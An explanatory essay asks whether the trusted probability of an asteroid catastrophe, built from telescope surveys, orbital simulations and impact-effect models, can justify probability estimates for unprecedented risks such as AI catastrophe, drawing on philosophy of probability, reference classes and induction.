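# Does the comparison with asteroid impacts justify probabilities for unprecedented risks?

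## What the comparison with asteroid impacts claims

An unprecedented risk is the risk of a kind of event that has not happened in recorded human history, such as a war that kills most of humanity or the loss of human control over artificial intelligence (AI). Some unprecedented risks are also existential, meaning that they are risks of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Governments and researchers want to know how probable these events are, but they have no past cases to count, so they disagree about whether to trust any estimate. They often use asteroids as an example in this debate. No one has witnessed an impact that threatened civilization, yet astronomers estimate the probability of one, and few people dispute their estimate.

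Put as simply as possible, the argument goes like this:

1. Recorded history contains no asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe.
2. Astronomers nevertheless give such an impact a probability that people widely trust.
3. So an event can lack any recorded case and still have a trustworthy probability.
4. So a catastrophe from a new technology can have one too.

The argument refutes the general rule that no event without a recorded case can have a trustworthy probability, because an asteroid impact is a counterexample. It does not by itself show that risks from a new technology can have trustworthy probabilities. That depends on how astronomers estimated the probability of an impact without a recorded case, and on whether a similar method would work for the technology.

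### Three uses of the comparison

People use the comparison as a precedent, as a base rate and as a yardstick, and each use needs its own justification.

People who use asteroid impacts as a precedent argue that an impact has a probability even without a recorded case, so another risk may have one too. A reader gave an example in a comment on *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities*, an essay from early 2026. The intelligent inhabitants of an Earth-sized planet that no meteor has ever hit see a Moon-sized meteor through their telescopes, coming straight at them. The reader thought it would be absurd for them to call the probability of their extinction unknowable, because they know enough physics and geology to work out what will follow. The essay's author agreed about the meteor but rejected the parallel with AI. The author replied that the inhabitants face a new event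 but know the mechanism from gravity and from watching other bodies, whereas people who argue about AI catastrophe are arguing about what the mechanism is.

A useful name for what divides the two is the generating process: whatever in the world produces the events that someone counts or forecasts. Anyone who cites the asteroid as a precedent has to show that people understand the generating process of the new risk well enough to calculate with it, or that they have other evidence that does the same work. (The reader's meteor is also easier than the usual case. Its inhabitants can see the object, while the familiar asteroid figure is a long-run rate for impacts in general.)

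Using the asteroid as a base rate means taking its probability as a starting estimate for another risk. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, collected benchmarks for the likelihood of human extinction and of AI capturing the resources available to humanity. One group of benchmarks consists of extinction threats that people have plausibly alleged, including asteroids, supernovae, gamma-ray bursts and biological weapons. The reasoning is that, where the case for danger from AI rests largely on intuitive argument, the odds of other alleged threats are a natural place to start. The justification depends on whether AI resembles those threats closely enough for their odds to be informative about its own. A good understanding of asteroids does not establish that resemblance, because the rate of impacts does not depend on anything about AI.

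Using asteroid impacts as a yardstick only conveys how large another probability is, as in "no more likely than a meteor strike". The American reactor safety study of 1975 compared reactor accidents with meteor strikes in this way. The comparison can also present other risks as more likely than an impact. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gives personal estimates of existential catastrophe over the next century: 1 in 1 million from an asteroid or comet, 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 10 from AI whose aims conflict with those of humans. Stern (2023), in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?*, suggests reading such figures as a ranking. Ord asks for a slightly stronger reading in a caveat quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, where he says readers should take the numbers as showing the right order of magnitude.

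Comparing a risk with asteroid impacts requires a probability for each, for comparable outcomes over the same period, and the other probability cannot be derived from the asteroid figure. The asteroid figure may also be uncertain. Stern cites a calculation by Jean-Marc Salotti that puts an extinction-level impact in the next century at around 1 in 300 million, some three hundred times below Ord's figure. Ord's estimate for AI is 100,000 times his own estimate for asteroids and 30 million times Salotti's, so AI ranks higher either way, but the ratio changes greatly. That ranking relies on Ord's estimate for AI, and Stern would put extinction from AI much lower.

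### Frequency, chance and credence

The word "probability" has several meanings, and the asteroid figure draws on more than one of them. One meaning is frequency, the number of times something happened divided by the number of times it could have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes problems with treating probability as frequency alone. If a coin is tossed only once, for example, the frequency of heads is either 0 or 1, whatever the coin's bias. Impacts that threaten civilization have a frequency of zero in recorded history. The asteroid figure is above zero, so it cannot be based only on a count of past catastrophes.

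A chance is a probability that belongs to a process in the world, regardless of what anyone believes. The standard example is radioactive decay. A radium atom has a roughly 0.0004 chance of decaying within a year.

A credence is a person's degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Philosophers have long defined it through betting. A person's credence in an event is 0.17 if she would either buy or sell, for 17 cents, a bet that pays one dollar if the event happens. This definition doesn't always work, because she may refuse to bet at all, or she may buy only below 5 cents and sell only above 40, which leaves no single number that expresses her opinion. Bets on catastrophe are also hard to collect, such as one that a man in Britain placed during the solar eclipse of August 1999, which would have paid a million pounds if the world ended. One remedy is to ask what price a person thinks is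 fair, whether or not she would place the bet.

These meanings connect. Someone who knows the chance of an event, and has no inside information about how it will turn out, should set her credence equal to that chance. The philosopher David Lewis called this the Principal Principle and wrote it, in simplified form, as

C(A | ch(A) = x) = x,

where C is the credence, A the event and ch(A) its chance. A similar rule ties credence to a known frequency in a suitable set of cases. The asteroid figure gets its authority from links of this kind. Astronomers combine counts of smaller impacts with physics to reach a rate, and anyone who accepts the counts and the physics has a reason to adopt that rate as her own credence.

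But a person can have a credence without any such backing. Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) defends stating probabilities even for events that never repeat and that nobody can model well, such as the destruction of humanity by AI. Much of the case is that percentages communicate more clearly than words. People are "very unlikely" to reach Pluto by 2050 and "very unlikely" to reach the Andromeda galaxy by then, but the second is far less likely, and a percentage can express the difference. Alexander also denies that a probability has to convey how much the person stating it knows. He argues that either outcome deserves 50% whether it comes from a coin that is certainly fair, a coin biased in an unknown direction, or a completely obscure process with two arbitrarily labelled outcomes.

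That seems right, and it is why a listener may want more than the number. After ten heads in a row, she should still put the chance of heads on the next toss at 50% for the fair coin, but well above 50% for the biased one. She cannot tell from "50%" alone which coin it is, or how far to change her estimate when new evidence comes in.

Critics of probabilities for unprecedented risks can accept that people have credences and still ask why anyone else should adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that an official who imposes burdens on others because of a probability owes an explanation, while a person who offers odds on a horse race does not. The rules of probability cannot provide that explanation. A person whose credences break the rules will accept a set of bets on which she is certain to lose, which philosophers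 call a Dutch book. But two people can both avoid a Dutch book even if one gives a catastrophe a probability of 1 in 10 and the other gives it 1 in 1 million, as long as each person's other credences are consistent with that probability.

A forecaster's record can sometimes be reason enough to trust a probability that comes without an explanation. Alexander describes a forecasting team, Samotsvety, whose probabilities are well calibrated: events it considers 17% likely happen about 17% of the time. An oil trader could sensibly use its numbers without asking how it reached them. Nobody can build up such a record on the end of the world. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* quotes Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions do not allow experimental verification, "at least not more than once". Success on elections and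 impeachments may still be some evidence, but one has to argue that the skill carries over. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, describes experts' probabilities of an AI catastrophe as best guesses made without much empirical evidence, and Alexander concedes that people should hold such probabilities more lightly than those about Mars landings.

### Reference classes and base rates

A count of similar cases is often the reason to adopt someone else's probability. The reference class is the set of past cases used to calculate how often an event occurs. That frequency is the base rate, which serves as the starting point of an estimate.

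In an example with invented figures, an insurer wants to know how likely a 22-year-old driver in a small town is to have an accident next year. Of the town's 10,000 drivers, 400 had an accident last year, a base rate of 4%. Of the 50,000 drivers under 25 whom the company insures nationwide, 4,500 had one, a base rate of 9%. Both counts are correct, and the driver belongs to both classes. The insurer could look only at drivers under 25 in that town, but if there are just 120 of them and 7 had accidents, the rate of about 6% is unreliable, because another year might easily bring 4 accidents or 10, which would make the rate about 3% or 8%.

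Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Insurers can manage this problem because the errors are fairly small and can be detected. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice of past data might shift an estimate of accident risk by about 20%, much less than in the invented example, and an insurer that chooses badly will learn of the mistake from later claims.

Other classes are so mixed that their frequencies are no guide to any one member. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives the example of a class with four members: the entry's author, the Eiffel Tower, a sandcastle on Santa Monica Beach and Mount Everest. Two of the four are less than seven feet tall, but it would be odd to conclude that the author has a 50% probability of being less than seven feet tall. Anyone who uses the asteroid figure as a base rate for AI has to show that a class of impacts, supernovae and computer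 systems is more like the insurer's drivers than like this list. A class of technologies has a similar problem. Most technologies have not destroyed the world, as Alexander points out, and that is a reason to start with a low probability. But AI is more likely to destroy the world than a new way of cracking walnuts is, so we can't get a probability for AI just by counting technologies and treating it as a typical one.

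### Degrees of being unprecedented

Asteroid impacts are an imperfect example of an unprecedented event. Human records contain no global catastrophe from an impact, but the geological record does. The asteroid that formed the Chicxulub crater, off the coast of what is now Mexico, struck 66 million years ago and burned everything within 1,000 kilometres, according to *Summary of The Precipice (1 of 4)*. Geologists have found no comparable trace of an earlier technological catastrophe.

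ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, observes that human extinction would require events that have been either very improbable historically or entirely unprecedented. Some events are only partly unprecedented. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, has argued that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015, because no country had ever left, but also belonged to wider classes such as failed negotiations or states withdrawing from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor, who quote the example, accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but consider extinction from AI much closer to unique than a Greek exit.

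A single ancient impact gives only a rough estimate of the long-run rate. If Chicxulub were the only impact of its size in 100 million years, a standard 95% confidence interval would stretch from about one such impact in 4 billion years to about one in 18 million. The inhabitants of the imaginary planet in the reader's comment can work out the danger they are in even though their planet has no crater. How well people understand the process that produces an event can therefore matter more than whether the event has ever happened. A war larger than any before it would be a new size of a familiar event. When the reactor study appeared in 1975, no commercial American reactor had had a major release of radiation, but engineers knew something about how often pumps and valves fail. An AI system escaping human control would be a new kind of event, and the people who try to forecast it do not yet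 agree on what would cause it.

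## How the probability of an asteroid catastrophe is calculated

Astronomers calculate how often objects above a given size hit the Earth by multiplying the number of such objects whose orbits bring them near the Earth by the average probability that any one of them will hit it in a year. The result is the impact rate, the average number of these objects that strike the Earth per year. Astronomers can estimate both numbers without anyone having seen a large impact. Calculating the probability of a catastrophe also requires an estimate of how large an impact must be to kill a large part of humanity, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

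### Counting what the telescopes miss

*NEOMOD 3* (Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues, 2024) carried out the calculation for near-Earth objects, the asteroids and comets whose orbits come within 1.3 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. It started from more than 15,000 such objects that the Catalina Sky Survey, a telescope programme in Arizona, detected between 2013 and 2022. The survey misses some objects, especially small ones, which are harder to see, so the calculation required knowing what fraction of each kind goes undetected. *NEOMOD 2* (Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the model, had already measured these fractions for the survey's telescope on Mount Lemmon.

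An object counts as detected if the survey's software finds it in at least three images of the same patch of sky on one night. The survey can miss an object because the telescope never points at it, because it is too faint, or because it moves so fast that its image smears into a streak. The telescope's log of more than 240,000 frames shows where it pointed. To measure how often the software misses faint objects, the team used asteroids with known orbits. They worked out from the orbits which asteroids should have appeared in each frame, then checked which of these the software had found. As a hypothetical example, if 400 known asteroids of a certain brightness crossed the field of view one night and the software found 300, the detection probability for that brightness would be 75%. The team did this separately for about 1,700 nights, because atmospheric conditions vary, and excluded nights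 with fewer than 250 known asteroids to test against.

The simplest correction would be to divide. If a survey finds 30 objects of a kind that it detects one time in ten, there are probably about 300 of them. The team's own correction also uses physics to work out which orbits are likely. Most near-Earth objects have escaped from the main asteroid belt between Mars and Jupiter, so the team simulated asteroids leaving eleven parts of the belt, added comets as a twelfth source, and recorded the orbits on which they ended up. Then they looked for the mixture of sources, and the number of objects at each brightness, that best explained what the telescope had found. They divided orbits and brightnesses into small bins and maximized

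Σ (nⱼ ln λⱼ − λⱼ),

where nⱼ is the number of objects the telescope found in bin j, and λⱼ is the number it should have found if the model were right, allowing for its misses.

The estimate can still be wrong because of errors in the asteroids' brightness values, which Nesvorný and colleagues took from an international catalogue that astronomers continue to revise. Between October 2022 and March 2023, such revisions reduced the number of known objects in the brightness range that corresponds to 1 km or more from 854 to 805. Nesvorný and colleagues calculated that this would lower their estimate for that range by 6%, from 936 to about 882.

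### From brightness to size

The damage from an impact depends on the object's mass, but a telescope records only its light, and a small pale asteroid can look as bright as a large dark one. The missing quantity is the albedo, the fraction of sunlight that a surface reflects. If H is the object's absolute magnitude (its brightness at a standard distance, on a scale where lower numbers are brighter) and p its albedo, its diameter is

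D = 1,329 km × 10^(−H/5) / √p.

An asteroid with an absolute magnitude (H) of 17.75 is 1 km across if it reflects 14% of the sunlight that hits it. If it reflects only 3%, it is 2.2 km across and has about ten times the mass.

Nesvorný and colleagues took the albedos from WISE, an infrared space telescope. Dark asteroids absorb more sunlight and give off more heat, so an infrared telescope finds dark and pale objects about equally well. WISE measured 428 near-Earth objects before its coolant ran out. They fall into two groups, a dark one with albedos around 3% and a brighter one around 17%. After correction, a little under a quarter belong to the dark group. A survey in visible light greatly underrepresents dark objects. In the team's worked example, they make up a quarter of all objects of any given size but only 2.5% of those with a given brightness.

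After converting brightness to size, the team estimated that there are 830 ± 60 near-Earth objects more than 1 km across and 20,000 ± 2,000 more than 140 m across. A 2011 analysis of the WISE data had estimated 981 ± 19 objects more than 1 km across. The two ranges for these larger objects do not overlap, so at least one of them was probably too narrow. Nesvorný and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier team's method of converting brightness to size. The disagreement changes the impact rate by only about 15%.

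The estimates for different sizes together make up the size-frequency relation, the rule that says how much rarer objects become as they grow larger. There are about 6.5 million near-Earth objects over 10 m, 30,000 over 100 m and 830 over 1 km. Over a limited range of sizes the number N of objects larger than D follows a power law,

N(>D) ∝ D^(−β),

but the exponent β changes along the way. Between about 40 m and 260 m it is 1.5, so that doubling the diameter cuts the number of objects to a little over a third. Above 1.3 km it is about 2.6, and doubling the diameter cuts the number to a sixth.

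Someone who had measured only the smaller objects could easily go wrong here. Extending the 1.5 exponent from 140 m up to 5 km would give about 90 objects over 5 km, whereas the fitted relation gives 15 to 20. Astronomers do not have to rely on such an extension, because large asteroids are the easiest to find. By 2002, according to Chapman (2002), in *Impact lethality and risks in today's world*, the census of Earth-approaching bodies over about 7 km was already complete, apart from rare comets arriving from the outer solar system. (People who estimate the largest possible war from smaller ones have no such census and have to trust the exponent.)

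### From the number of objects to an impact rate

The other factor in the multiplication is each object's probability of hitting the Earth, which comes from the simulations behind the model. The team followed 100,000 test bodies from each source under the gravity of the Sun and the planets, and recorded every collision with a planet. For the largest near-Earth objects, the probability is about 1.5 in a thousand per million years. It is between 1.8 and 2 in a thousand for objects a little over 1 km across, and 2.6 in a thousand for objects a few tens of metres across. The probability is higher for small objects because more of them come from a region at the inner edge of the asteroid belt that sends them onto orbits close to the Earth's.

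With a value in that range, the impact rate for objects over 1 km is

830 × 0.00188 ≈ 1.56 impacts per million years,

or one every 640,000 years on average. Nesvorný and colleagues give a range of 570,000 to 660,000 years, depending on how they treat albedo. If impacts happen independently and at a constant rate, the probability of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the rate per year. When λt is small this is almost exactly λt. For a century it comes to 0.000156, or about 1 in 6,400.

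The team finds about 30 impacts per billion years for objects over 5 km. That is one every 33 million years, or a probability of about 1 in 330,000 per century. An earlier calculation by members of the same group, using a different method for very large objects, gave 16 to 32 impacts per billion years.

These are averages over a very long time. An impact is as likely next year as in any particular year tens of thousands of years from now, and Chapman warns against taking an interval of several hundred thousand years to mean that no impact will happen for that long.

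### Checks on the impact rate

An impact rate for the Earth implies a rate for the Moon, where craters last for billions of years. Nesvorný and colleagues assumed that about 20 objects hit the Earth for each one that hits the Moon, that a 1-km object leaves a lunar crater about 20 km across, and that a 40-m object leaves one about 1 km across. Their predicted number of craters lies between the two standard counts, which two other groups made in 1995 and 2001. The prediction also reproduces a bend in the 1995 count, where the number of craters decreases less steeply with size above about 1.5 km.

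The agreement is good evidence for the general level of the rate, because crater counts do not depend on telescopes, albedos or simulated orbits. This evidence is weakest for the impacts that matter most, because craters over 10 km are too scarce to count on the Moon's younger surfaces. Researchers have to use older terrain, which a different population of objects may have hit. Chapman is confident that impact rates at every size have stayed within a factor of a few since the heavy bombardment of the early solar system ended about 3.8 billion years ago, except probably for brief showers that added little to the total.

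Another check is whether the estimate has changed as the data improved. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) collects eight estimates for objects over 140 m. The earliest is from 1941, when the astronomer Fletcher Watson wrote that the Earth probably goes at least 100,000 years between collisions with minor planets, though he gave no size. Ernst Öpik's 1958 estimate was 4.6 in 100,000 per year, and two estimates from the 2020s are both 4 in 100,000. Seven of the eight lie between 1 and 10 in 100,000 per year, and the exception, from 1997, is 50 in 100,000. Astronomers had found very few near-Earth objects in 1958 and have now found more than 11,000 over 140 m. If the early discoveries had been unrepresentative, the later ones should have shifted the estimate.

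Nugent and colleagues also added an estimate of their own, which shows how little is needed to get the right order of magnitude. Six undergraduates generated 5 million imaginary objects from the NEOMOD 2 model and had a NASA orbit service follow each of them for 150 years. Three hit the Earth. That makes

3 / (5,000,000 × 150) = 4 × 10⁻⁹ per object per year,

and multiplying by an estimated 22,800 real objects gives 9 in 100,000 per year. With only three hits the result is rough. A standard 95% interval would run from about 2 to 27 in 100,000. Nor is it fully independent, since the imaginary objects came from the model whose impact rate it was supposed to check. It tests the orbital part of the calculation and leaves the count of objects untested.

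Despite the long agreement, every survey could have missed the same kind of object. Nugent and colleagues name objects from other stars, of which astronomers had found two at the time of writing. They also consider long-period comets less well understood than near-Earth asteroids. These comets can arrive three times as fast as an asteroid, which gives them nine times the energy for the same mass. Morrison, Chapman and Slovic estimate in *The Impact Hazard* (1993) that comet impacts are less than a quarter as frequent as asteroid impacts of the same energy, so comets would have to be far more common than estimated to change the total much.

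NEOMOD 3 predicts fewer impacts by small asteroids than satellite records indicate. Objects about 10 m across explode in the atmosphere as fireballs, and satellites used mainly for military surveillance record the flashes. These records indicate that an object of at least 10 m arrives about once every 10 years, while the model gives an interval of about 40 years. Nesvorný and colleagues call the fourfold gap "a problem" and suggest two explanations. First, they had few albedo measurements for objects under 100 m and extrapolated from larger ones. If the small ones are darker than assumed, each is larger than estimated, and more of them are at least 10 m across. Second, the Earth's gravity may tear apart weak, dark asteroids that pass close by and leave the fragments on orbits that often lead back to the Earth. When the team made a rough allowance for such break-ups in NEOMOD 2, the interval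 for objects of about this size fell from 29 years to 17.

An error of this size is serious, but researchers could detect it because they did not have to wait long for real impacts to compare with the model. The error should matter less for large objects. By the NEOMOD 2 estimate, astronomers have found only about 0.3% of the objects around 10 m, so nearly the whole count comes from the correction for missed objects. They have found nearly all the objects over 1 km, so that count needs little correction.

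### From an average rate to a forecast for one asteroid

Astronomers can only use an average rate for objects they have not found. Once they find an object and track it, they can calculate where it will be for the next century or so, and the average no longer applies to it. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that they have now identified the paths of 95% of asteroids over 1 km. If none of these is going to hit the Earth this century, the remaining danger comes from the 5% still missing, and 5% of 1 in 6,400 is 1 in 128,000. That is close to the figure that ÓhÉigeartaigh quotes from Ord, 1 in 120,000 for the coming century. The long-run rate has not changed, but the probability for this century is about twenty times lower because astronomers now know where most of these asteroids are going.

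The asteroid 2024 YR4, discovered in late 2024, shows how such a forecast develops. It is about 60 m across, large enough to destroy a city but far too small to cause a global catastrophe. Early observations could not rule out a collision with Earth on 22 December 2032. The probability peaked at 3.1%, the highest ever for a possible asteroid impact, according to Live Science's *'City killer' asteroid will narrowly miss the moon, James Webb Telescope reveals*. Further observations reduced it to zero within months, but a collision with the Moon on the same day remained possible.

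de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, give enough detail to reconstruct the probability for the Moon. In 2025 the best prediction was that the asteroid would pass 269,000 km from the Earth, measured along one axis, with a standard error of 23,000 km. It would hit the Moon if it passed between 257,870 and 260,500 km. A bell curve with that centre and that width has about 4.2% of its area over that narrow band, and NASA (2026) gave the probability as 4.3%. In February 2026 the team observed the asteroid again with the James Webb Space Telescope, when it was too faint for any other telescope. The new prediction was 280,610 km with a standard error of 720 km. The nearest edge of the band was now 28 standard errors away, which rules out a collision.

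NASA stressed that the asteroid's path had not changed, only the knowledge of it. The asteroid was always going to miss, so the 4.3% was a credence. Anyone had good reason to adopt it, since it followed from measured positions, known measurement errors and the laws of motion. Such a probability often rises at first because new observations shrink the region where the asteroid might pass, and the Earth or the Moon takes up a growing share of that region while still inside it. Once the Earth or the Moon lies outside the region, the probability drops to zero.

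The forecast passed two tests. Webb found the asteroid half a standard error from its predicted position. When the probability of an impact on the Moon was still about 4%, Deen and Lam (2026), in *2024 YR4*, searched images from 2016 for faint traces of the asteroid. Their candidates implied that it would pass 22,001 km from the Moon's centre, compared with 22,900 ± 800 km from the Webb data. Farnocchia (2026), in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*, reports that, as of September 2026, the asteroid cannot hit the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

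Astronomers can miscalculate the probability of an impact even when the physics is good. In 1998 an astronomer announced that 1997 XF11, an asteroid large enough to end civilization, would come so close to Earth in 2028 that the probability of an impact might be as high as 0.1%. According to Chapman, the data the astronomer already had implied a probability of about 1 in 10⁴². Chapman concludes that, in general, when someone calculates a very small probability, an error in the calculation is more likely than the event itself. The International Astronomical Union responded to the announcement by creating a procedure for other experts to check such calculations within 72 hours. They can do this because several groups can run the same data through the same equations.

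### The energy at which an impact becomes a global catastrophe

Morrison and colleagues define a global catastrophe as one that kills more than a quarter of the world's population. They would expect an impact to cause one if its energy exceeded the catastrophe threshold, which they put between 50,000 and 5 million megatons of TNT, with a nominal value of 500,000.

That range covers a factor of 100 in energy. Energy grows with the cube of the diameter, so for stony asteroids at typical speed, the range corresponds to diameters from just under 1 km to just under 4 km. Combining those diameters with the size-frequency relation from NEOMOD 3 gives roughly the following long-run averages.

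| Catastrophe threshold (megatons) | Diameter of a stony asteroid | Average interval between impacts above the threshold | Probability per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | about 1 km | 640,000 years | 1 in 6,400 |
| 500,000 | about 1.6 km | 1.6 million years | 1 in 16,000 |
| 5 million | about 4 km | 18 million years | 1 in 180,000 |

(Morrison and colleagues gave an interval of 500,000 years for the nominal threshold, using an older curve based on lunar craters.) The uncertainty about the threshold changes the answer by a factor of nearly 30, while the number of objects over 1 km is uncertain by about 7%. Better telescopes can therefore do little to narrow the estimate of the long-run probability of a catastrophe, although they can show that no large object is on its way.

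The threshold is hard to pin down because the blast would cause only a small share of the deaths. Morrison and colleagues estimated the blast by scaling up from the Tunguska explosion of 1908, which released 10 to 20 megatons and flattened a Siberian forest. Their rule is that an explosion of Y megatons devastates about 10,000 × Y^(2/3) hectares. At 500,000 megatons that is 63 million hectares, somewhat more than the area of France. With their figure for average population density, the blast from an impact on land would kill about 13 million people. A catastrophe at the threshold would kill a quarter of the world's population, which was about 1.4 billion people in 1993, so nearly all the deaths would have to come from indirect effects, above all failed harvests.

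The harvests would fail because an impact throws fine dust into the stratosphere, where it blocks sunlight. Cooling of a few degrees over many months is enough to cut crop yields severely. Morrison and colleagues relied on modelling by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon and others. In their model, an impact of 100,000 megatons has effects like those of the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which caused the "year without a summer", with crops failing in at least some regions. At 1 million megatons, less than 1% of sunlight gets through and the whole planet freezes. Toon's group called the range in between a grey area, and Morrison and colleagues set the nominal threshold towards its upper end.

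Researchers have some evidence for the physical part of this. Computer codes that reproduce nuclear weapons tests can also simulate larger explosions, and Chapman considers the extrapolation to civilization-ending impacts robust. The extrapolation is long, however, since the largest bomb ever tested released about 50 megatons, a ten-thousandth of the nominal threshold. Further evidence came in 1994, when fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter with energies roughly those of a 2-km asteroid hitting the Earth. The largest fragments left dark patches in Jupiter's upper atmosphere that lasted for months, and several of the patches were wider than the Earth. This supports the claim that an impact of this size can darken a large area, but Jupiter has no land surface to throw up dust, and the impacts couldn't show how darkening would affect crops.

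The list of effects has changed over time. Researchers once considered nitric acid a main consequence of the impact that killed the dinosaurs, but later gave more weight to sulphuric acid because the rock at the impact site was rich in sulphates. Chapman argues that such revisions matter little because an impact would cause many kinds of damage at once, so if one turned out milder than expected, others would remain. That is a good reason to expect severe harm, but it does not establish the impact energy at which deaths would exceed a quarter of humanity. Nugent and colleagues note that there is little data on global effects with which to test the models, and they quote Toon's hope "that no large-scale terrestrial experiments occur" to expose the mistakes in the theory. They report that researchers use volcanic eruptions, nuclear tests and ancient impacts as proxies.

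Physics can predict little of what would happen after the harvests failed. Few countries store enough food for a year, so Morrison and colleagues expect mass starvation, and they think that economic and political structures might also collapse. They say they do not know how strongly these effects would reinforce one another, or how resilient society would be. According to Chapman, some commentators see civilization as fragile, because most people cannot feed themselves without shops and trade, and a breakdown of order could lead to wars and a long dark age. Others point to recoveries from plague and world war, and expect people to cooperate. But Chapman notes that recovery after the Second World War depended partly on help from countries that had suffered less, and such help might not be available after a global catastrophe.

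The death toll also depends on warning. With ten years' notice, governments could grow and store enough food to last through the darkness, but whether they would is a political question. An asteroid that arrived without warning could therefore cross the threshold when an identical one that followed a decade of preparation would not. Astronomical surveys cannot measure this difference, and no past case shows how a modern economy would cope with losing a year's harvest everywhere at once.

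ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a proposal by Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risk, to use a much lower threshold. Baum suggests a diameter of 100 m for impacts that might be globally catastrophic, because it is so uncertain what would make civilization collapse. In NEOMOD 3, about 73 impacts of that size occur per million years, or roughly 1 in 140 per century. Most of them would presumably kill far less than a quarter of humanity, so this figure does not estimate the probability of a catastrophe that severe. But even when everyone accepts the same impact rate, the result depends strongly on a judgement about what would make civilization collapse.

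### From a catastrophe to extinction

Morrison and colleagues write that an impact at the catastrophe threshold would destabilize civilization without threatening the human species. Extinction would take a much larger object, and researchers disagree about how much larger.

The usual comparison is with the Chicxulub asteroid, which was 10 to 15 km across and ended the age of the dinosaurs. Chapman is certain that an impact of that size today would make humans extinct. It would release about a thousand times the energy of a civilization-ending impact, start fires around the world, and cause months of complete darkness followed by years of winter. Chapman argues that even a trained survivalist could not live off burned, frozen and poisoned land. Ord also holds that such an impact would threaten extinction. *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact* (Salotti, 2022) takes a 100-km object as the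 case that would end the species, and ÓhÉigeartaigh lists Salotti among those who believe that some human populations would survive a 10-km impact.

Chapman's own account of the dinosaurs' extinction gives some support to the view that some people might survive a similar impact. To explain why any large animals survived, he imagines a small herd sheltering in a cave with a hot spring on a remote island, and suggests that a species might survive even if 99.99999% of its members died. The same fraction of deaths among today's 8 billion people would leave about 800 alive. Humans can also store food, burn fuel and build shelters, which no dinosaur could. But we cannot tell from the crater record whether 800 scattered people could find one another and raise children in such a world.

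The probability depends heavily on the size of the object. Chapman puts an impact by a 10-to-15-km object at about 1 in a million per century. For a 100-km object, Salotti estimates a probability of 0.03 to 0.3 over the next billion years, or between 1 in 330 million and 1 in 33 million per century. The figure of 1 in 300 million that Stern cites is near the low end of this range. Salotti adds that people would usually have a long warning of such an object, perhaps long enough to settle on other planets. Salotti considers giant comets from the outer solar system the greatest threat, at about 2 in a trillion per century. Even if Ord and Salotti agreed on every impact rate, they could still reach very different probabilities of extinction, because they disagree about whether anyone could survive years of cold and darkness.

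## Checking whether a known rate or method applies to a new risk

Someone estimating another risk can borrow the asteroid calculation's method or its rate. Either way, they are reasoning from studied cases to an unstudied one. Philosophers disagree about what makes such reasoning sound, but their work suggests five tests a reader can apply to an estimate.

### Every probability depends on a comparison

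The insurer in the earlier example got different accident rates for the same young driver, depending on which drivers it counted. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this problem affects every interpretation of probability that can guide action, not only the one that defines probability as frequency. Some philosophers define a probability as the share of equally possible cases in which an event happens, but that share depends on how one divides up the cases. Others define it as the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, and they have to decide which features belong to the set-up. Someone who treats probabilities as credences has to choose a class when she tries to match her credence to a known frequency, because the event belongs to many classes with different frequencies. She can avoid the choice by requiring only that her credences be consistent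 with one another, but Hájek objects that such a permissive theory doesn't make clear why anyone should act on those credences.

Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional, written P(A | B), the probability of A given B. For example, the earlier figures of 1 in 6,400 and 1 in 128,000 for an object over 1 km hitting the Earth this century do not conflict. The first is conditional only on the long-run rate, while the second is also conditional on surveys having found most of these objects and none on course to hit. Hájek concedes that part of the problem remains, because someone still has to choose B before acting. The choice is easy for asteroids, since the second figure uses more of the evidence. It is harder for a new technology, because nobody has a frequency for cases with the features that make people worry about it.

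*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that the problem becomes less serious when someone makes many predictions at once, although statistics alone cannot solve it for an individual case. This helps a company insuring 50,000 young drivers much more than a forecaster assessing one possible extinction.

### The facts behind an inference

Chemists conclude from a few samples that all bismuth melts at 271°C, but it would be rash to conclude that all wax melts at 91°C because a few samples do. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, points out that the two inferences have the same form, so no general rule about form can explain why one is safer. The bismuth inference is safer because bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, though sulphur is an exception because it has several forms with different melting points.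 "Wax" is a name for various mixtures, whose melting points differ. Norton concludes that "all induction is local", meaning that particular facts about a subject justify particular inferences within it.

The argument that AI catastrophes can have a trustworthy probability because asteroid impacts have one also depends on a fact that justifies the inference. Norton would advise stating that fact and examining it. It is very hard to judge whether arguments by analogy are reliable in general. It is easier to judge whether, for example, a technology's accidents so far have the same causes as the catastrophe people fear, and anyone who is unsure can look for more evidence.

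The strongest objection to Norton concerns how induction could have started. Chemists learned that elements are uniform by generalizing from earlier samples, and on Norton's theory that inference also needed a fact to license it. Kelly (2010), in *Hume, Norton, and Induction Without Rules*, considers the moment just before anyone had learned anything by induction. People knew only what they had observed, what they could deduce from it, and perhaps some truths that need no observation. Kelly doubts that any of this could license a first inference beyond observation. If every such inference requires a fact that people can learn only by induction, nobody could have made the first one.

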